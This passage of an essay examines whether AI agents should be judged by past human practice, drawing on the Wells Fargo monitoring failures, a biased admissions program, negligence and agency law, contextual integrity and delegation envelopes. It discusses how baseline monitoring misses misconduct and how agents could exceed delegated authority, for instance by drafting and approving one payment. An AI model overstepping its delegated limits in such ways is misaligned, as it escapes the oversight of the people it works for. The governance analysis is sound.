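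The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) describes how the bank also compared employees with their peers to detect misconduct. The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued this decision against a former risk officer of the retail division, then set it aside nine months later in a settlement. Under the OCC's *Consent Order* (2025), the officer admitted none of the findings, and the settlement is not a ruling on the merits. The decision's figures are therefore the regulator's account of the evidence and no longer have the force of official findings. An OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that all the agency's enforcement actions in the scandal had been "warranted and fully supported".

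According to that account, from July 2014 the bank flagged employees above the 99.99th percentile for suspected simulated funding, about four people a month. In April 2015 it lowered the cutoff to the 99.95th percentile, which raised the monthly number to about 18.

A percentile cutoff flags a fixed share of people regardless of how they behave. Among 40,000 employees, a cutoff at the 99.99th percentile flags four, whether ten or 20,000 of them are culprits, and it would still flag four if everyone's suspicious activity doubled. In 2013 the bank had used fixed thresholds, such as 50 suspicious accounts in five months, and in November of that year it flagged 38 people for suspected simulated funding.

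The consulting firm PwC later identified about a million accounts, opened between January 2013 and September 2016, that might have involved simulated funding. The OCC estimated that all the bank's monitoring for this practice had flagged about 700 employees, who could have opened about 24,500 of those accounts, or 2.4%. Both figures are uncertain, because PwC counted every account it couldn't rule out, which may have included legitimate ones, and the OCC had to guess how many accounts each flagged employee had opened. But the gap is so wide that more exact figures would hardly change the conclusion that the monitoring missed most of the simulated funding.

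Other checks also tolerated common faults. When a colleague accused an employee of opening an unauthorized account, the bank closed the case if fewer than 15% of the employee's new accounts lacked signatures and no customer had complained. Wells Fargo reported that its chief executive and other leaders were pleased to learn that the bank dismissed only about 1% of the division's employees a year for sales violations, because this seemed to show that nearly everyone behaved well. The directors pointed out that the 1% included only employees who had been caught, and that dismissing 1% every year adds up.

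If the bank had given the same work to an agent and judged it by what staff did, moving a customer's money to make a new account look active would have matched past behavior. A better available standard was whether the customer had asked for the account. The bank did phone customers in some cases, but no more than five per employee, and it usually sent a case to investigators only after three customers confirmed the problem.

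### A program that copied an admissions panel

Records can also contain unfair decisions that nobody at the time regarded as misconduct. In the 1970s, a dean at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to do the first sorting of applications by imitating the staff's past decisions. When the school tested it alongside the human panel, the two agreed 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial sorting.

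Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program had discriminated against women and people with non-European names, as Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson reported in *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an article in the *British Medical Journal*. As many as 60 of the school's 2,000 or so applicants each year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. The program had learned to reproduce the panel's existing bias.

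The school measured the program's success by how closely it matched the panel's decisions, so a more accurate copy would have scored higher while still treating the same applicants unfairly. Comparing the school with others wouldn't have revealed the unfairness either, since St George's had more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. However, investigators could examine how the program weighed a name, which is much harder to do with a group of doctors reading forms.

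A copied bias can also spread. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues generally that institutions may reproduce or amplify inequality when biased outputs become routine practice. If an agent rejects certain applicants this year, next year's baseline will show even more consistent rejection, and a reviewer may mistake that consistency for agreement.

### Custom in court

Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care. Defendants often argue that everyone in their trade does the same thing they did, so judges have had to decide how much weight to give usual practice.

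In *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903), the US Supreme Court declined to treat usual practice as the legal standard of care. In 1899, a conductor in Texas ordered a brakeman named Behymer onto the icy roofs of some freight cars to release their brakes. The engine pulled the cars onto the main track and stopped suddenly, and Behymer fell between them. The railroad argued that its liability should depend on whether it had handled the train in the usual way. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," but that reasonable prudence sets the standard, whether or not people usually meet it. Some jerking was normal on freight trains, but a jury could still find that a crew should stop gently with a man on an icy roof.

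In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand applied the same principle to a whole industry. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank a barge from each tow. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning, and four other tows had taken shelter, but the tugs' owner had not supplied radios and the crew's own sets weren't working. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed common practice. Hand wrote that common prudence usually is reasonable prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are so important that people must take them even if nobody else does.

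Hand noted that there was no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and some didn't, although lawyers often quote the passage above as if the court had overruled one. In *SEC v. Crofters* (1972), excerpted in the legal database vLex, a federal court in Ohio read Hand's opinion narrowly, writing that judges will override an industry's custom only when later technology has made the custom negligent. American courts have also traditionally given more weight to the usual practice of doctors than to that of railroads.

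Even on the narrow reading, a company that used agents carelessly couldn't excuse itself by showing that others did too. The finding that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off might help it, but failing to use a cheap and reliable check would count against it, much as the lack of radios did. Following the baseline is likewise only limited evidence of care. A payment that matches five years of practice probably wasn't reckless, but the match wouldn't excuse it if the agent's inbox contained an email warning about the supplier's account.

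### When silence becomes permission

Past conduct plays a larger part in agency law, which concerns whether people had the authority to act, than in negligence law, which concerns how carefully they acted. In agency law, an agent is someone who acts for another person or organization, called the principal, and can commit the principal to contracts.

A principal can grant authority expressly, for example in a job description. But no instructions cover everything, so courts also recognize implied authority. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), this is authority to do what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent who sends an urgent package by an expensive FedEx service without instructions about price. The agent probably has implied authority, given the urgency and how commonly people use FedEx.

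A principal can also create authority by tolerating what an agent does. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), an influential summary of American law, treats a principal's acquiescence in a series of acts as a sign that the agent is authorized to do similar things in future. In *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* (1990), a Kentucky church had hired a man to paint its building. He brought in his brother to help, and the brother fell from a ladder. The church argued that nobody had authorized the painter to hire anyone. The court held that he had implied authority, partly because the church had let him hire his brother on earlier jobs.

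A clerk at the manufacturer could make the same argument if the finance director knew for two years that the clerk was paying reliable suppliers before the delivery notes arrived, and never objected. The director couldn't then fairly treat the next early payment as theft. The director's knowledge matters because silence suggests consent only where a reasonable person who disagreed would have spoken up, and nobody can object to something they had no way of noticing. Only about half of organizations can audit every action their agents take, so many have been silent about actions they never saw.

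The law has not settled whether acquiescence can authorize an AI agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) describes computer programs as instruments of their users that cannot be legal agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites an older comparison of such software to "a typewriter, a calculator, or a fax machine". On that view, a program cannot have authority of its own, and the company is responsible for how it uses the program.

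Much recent scholarship uses agency law as a guide to designing and governing AI agents, whatever their legal status. *Governing AI Agents* draws on the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's point that people entrusted with power may use it for only some of the purposes it could serve. An invoice agent's password may let it open any supplier's file, and its predecessors may have opened many of them, but the agent is still entitled to open only the files its job requires.

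The test of what an agent "reasonably understands" is harder to transfer. A clerk who has paid early for years may still recognize that a supplier close to bankruptcy is a different case. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* quotes the rule in the *Restatement (Third)* that an agent has no authority if it couldn't reasonably have believed that the grant covered the act. A company could apply this test by asking what a sensible clerk would have concluded from the same instructions and history, but a baseline supplies only the history.

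A company's tolerance of an agent's conduct can also bind it to outsiders. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a principal has given an agent ostensible authority if its words or conduct led a third party to believe the agent had authority, and the third party reasonably relied on this. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has agreed to a supplier's price increases for two years, and the company has paid each time. If the company then refuses the latest increase because an internal rule required a manager's approval, the supplier can plausibly argue that the past payments showed the agent didn't need approval. Courts might accept this argument even if they treat the agent as a mere instrument, because the company's own conduct misled the supplier.

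### From a clerk to an agent

Suppose the finance director did authorize the clerks, by long silence, to pay early, and an agent now takes over their work. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which mainly concerns websites that block people's AI agents, provides one argument for letting the agent inherit the permission. When people exercise a right through an authorized delegate, the delegate doesn't need a new right of its own. The paper compares this to a patient whose chosen surrogate makes medical decisions, where blocking the surrogate would block the patient's authority. By the same reasoning, an employee who may read a customer's record may have an agent read it.

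According to the paper, an agent also does wrong if it goes beyond the delegated task, for example by collecting training data for the company that made it. The argument covers rights that a person actually holds, but the clerks broke a rule by paying early, and the director chose not to punish them. People often tolerate such breaches for reasons that depend on who commits them and how often, and a company can consider each of those reasons separately.

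| Why the director tolerated early payment | Whether the reason applies to the agent |
|---|---|
| **It keeps good suppliers happy** | Yes |
| **The clerk knows which suppliers are reliable** | Only if the agent has that information and uses it |
| **Each clerk does it about 100 times a year** | Only if the company sets a cap |
| **A clerk who abused it would risk dismissal** | No, so a named person has to answer for the agent's payments |

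A tolerable habit can become expensive simply because an agent repeats it more often. Suppose the goods never arrive after one early payment in 200, and the average payment is $4,000. A clerk who makes 100 early payments a year costs the company about $2,000. An agent that pays all 10,000 invoices early would cost about $200,000 at the same rate, and the rate would probably rise, because the clerk made early payments only to suppliers with a good record. A dishonest supplier who found out that the agent pays every invoice early could also send it repeated false invoices, while a clerk would probably become suspicious after the second.

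The law relies partly on fear of consequences. *AI Agents and the Law* notes that agents who exceed their authority become liable for what they did, which helps to limit their actions. An AI agent has no wages, savings or career to lose. The company can shut it down, but that doesn't compensate anyone, and the threat may not influence the agent the way the threat of dismissal influences a clerk. The clerks behaved well partly because they faced consequences that the agent doesn't, so their record doesn't show what would happen without those consequences.

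Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that organizations have always had a gap between the authority they document and the authority people exercise, and that human judgment has made up for it. On this account, agents remove that judgment. Shariff proposes scoring the size of the gap by comparing decision logs with written rules, mapping who influences whom, and interviewing staff. Nobody has yet tested the score in a real organization. Still, the argument fits the earlier point that logs don't record restraint. The director could tolerate a loose rule because the clerks often declined to use it.

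People also seem to treat an agent's permissions as provisional. Wu and colleagues found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake.

### The cost of a stricter standard

A company doesn't always have to hold agents to a stricter standard than its staff. Suppose a manufacturer's clerks make mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice, on 50 of its 10,000 payments a year, and an agent would make 20. If the directors try to be safe by refusing to use the agent until it makes fewer than ten, the company will have 30 more mistakes a year than it would with the agent. Having a clerk check every payment the agent makes would cost $150,000 a year at $15 a check, and a clerk who spent only eight seconds on each wouldn't catch much.

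A strict rule can also lead employees to bypass the approved agent. If the agent has to wait three days for a delivery note and a clerk doesn't, a busy employee has a reason to make the payment themselves or to run an unapproved agent under their own name. The company would then have the same early payments and a less informative log. Sometimes the written rule is out of date. If the warehouse stopped issuing paper delivery notes last year, an agent that requires one will never make a payment.

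Besides the average number of mistakes, the comparison should consider how large they are and whether they cluster. If the clerks make 50 mistakes and the agent makes 20, the clerks' mistakes are probably small and scattered, while the agent's might all happen on one morning and benefit one thief. The company could address this directly by capping how much the agent can pay early in a day, without requiring it to outperform the clerks at everything. A stricter standard is easiest to defend where the company can name a safeguard that the clerks had and the agent lacks.

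Applying different standards to agents and staff can also be unfair to staff. If the company enforces the delivery-note rule only against the agent, a clerk who later gets into trouble over an early payment can reasonably ask whether the rule applies to people. Enforcing it against everyone would at least be honest, but it might end a practice that worked well.

### Presuming in favor of established norms

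The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a compromise for questions about privacy, called contextual integrity, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and expanded it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that people care more about information flowing appropriately than about keeping it secret. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

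To judge a new practice, she first identifies the setting, such as medicine or work. She then describes who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence. If the new practice changes any of these in a way that breaks an established norm of the setting, the presumption is against it. Supporters can overcome the presumption by showing that the change better serves moral and political values, such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting.

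Suppose an employee at the manufacturer sends a sick note to the personnel office to arrange leave, and an agent that plans factory shifts starts reading sick notes to predict who will be absent. If the agent uses the personnel office's account, a baseline may show nothing unusual, because that account opens sick notes every day. But under Nissenbaum's framework, both the recipient of the information and the terms on which it was shared have changed. The employee gave it in confidence to arrange leave, and the agent is using it to plan shifts around the employee's absence. The company would have to justify this change, and saving an hour of scheduling probably wouldn't be enough.

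There can also be strong reasons to overturn an established norm. For example, many companies have discouraged staff from discussing their pay. Even if that custom is long-standing, it can hide the fact that women earn less than men for the same work.

Contextual integrity treats a norm as an expectation about how people should behave, so counting what they have done can't establish one. A company may have broken a norm a thousand times. An action can also respect a norm without any precedent, such as telling a paramedic about an employee's allergy for the first time. People would therefore need to describe the norms, and software could use past behavior only as one source of evidence about them.

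Critics can object that the presumption favors whoever benefited from the old arrangements, since the burden falls on those who want change. Nissenbaum allows for challenges, but someone has to notice the problem and be able to complain. The applicants St George's rejected couldn't see how the school had treated everyone else. The framework also offers less guidance in settings too new to have settled norms, including much of the work between agents. Nissenbaum designed it for information, so extending it to payments or purchases would require an account of what counts as an appropriate flow of money.

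### Authority that someone has approved

An organization can also use the past without deferring to it by requiring a person with the right authority to approve a rule before an agent can rely on it. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the resulting set of permitted actions a delegation envelope. They point out that institutions already do this when they approve a rule once instead of approving each action under it.

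In their version, an action a falls inside the envelope D only if it meets four conditions:

D = {a : σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a)}

σ requires that the action fit what the user asked for, ε that it rest on permitted and current evidence, π that it follow an approved method, and ι that the agent have the institution's authority to take it. In their example, an agent changes an employee's flight because a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher. It also has to use the current travel policy and flight information less than 15 minutes old. For an international trip it has to ask.

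Software often can't verify with certainty that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb require more confidence for more serious actions. If the software assigns a 97% probability to each condition, and the uncertainties are independent, the probability that all four hold is only 0.97⁴, or about 89%. That might be enough to reformat a document, but not to send $50,000.

The limits on an agent's behavior need to cover sequences of actions as well as single actions. A company may let the same person draft payments and approve payments, but forbid anyone to do both for one payment. A baseline built from single actions would include both steps, so it would not flag an agent that drafted and approved the same payment.

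Armesto and Kolb want to prevent agents from silently reusing outdated patterns of approval, among other failures. Before an agent absorbs a routine, they would require the routine to be frequent, have a stable written form and comply reliably with its rules. The company would also have to test it on slightly altered cases, monitor it, and be able to reverse or contain the damage from foreseeable failures. A long record of repetition would satisfy only the first requirement. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments, and both authors are executives at a company that develops related systems.

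Explicit approval has problems too, because the people who give it may just be approving what they are used to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, found that practitioners decided on permissions partly by familiarity, along with scope, risk and how well the task suited the agent. They rarely made a full assessment of what the agent was about to do. If a director signs off on a rule because it describes the usual practice, that approval adds little to the case for using the practice as a baseline.

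*Governing AI Agents* argues that instructions always leave gaps, which agents will have to fill by interpretation. Approved rules will have such gaps too. Past practice is a natural guide for filling them, so agents tend to fall back on it. A company can require agents to ask a person instead, but only if it has enough people to answer.

Armesto and Kolb distinguish authorization from ethical legitimacy, since a harmful policy can authorize a harmful action. Wells Fargo's sales goals, for example, were official policy. Explicit approval is still useful because it identifies who made the decision and gives others something specific to challenge. Shariff would have business, technical and governance staff each confirm the score independently before anyone relied on it, because each group can detect problems that the others can't.

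The manufacturer could use its payment history to draft the agent's rules. Suppose the software reports that 30% of payments go out before the delivery note arrives. The finance director would see which suppliers received these payments, how often the goods failed to arrive, and what the written rule requires. The director might then let the agent pay early for suppliers with three years of complete deliveries, up to $5,000 per invoice and $20,000 a day, with a new decision due in twelve months. Or the director might decide that the clerks should never have paid early, and require both them and the agent to wait for the note.
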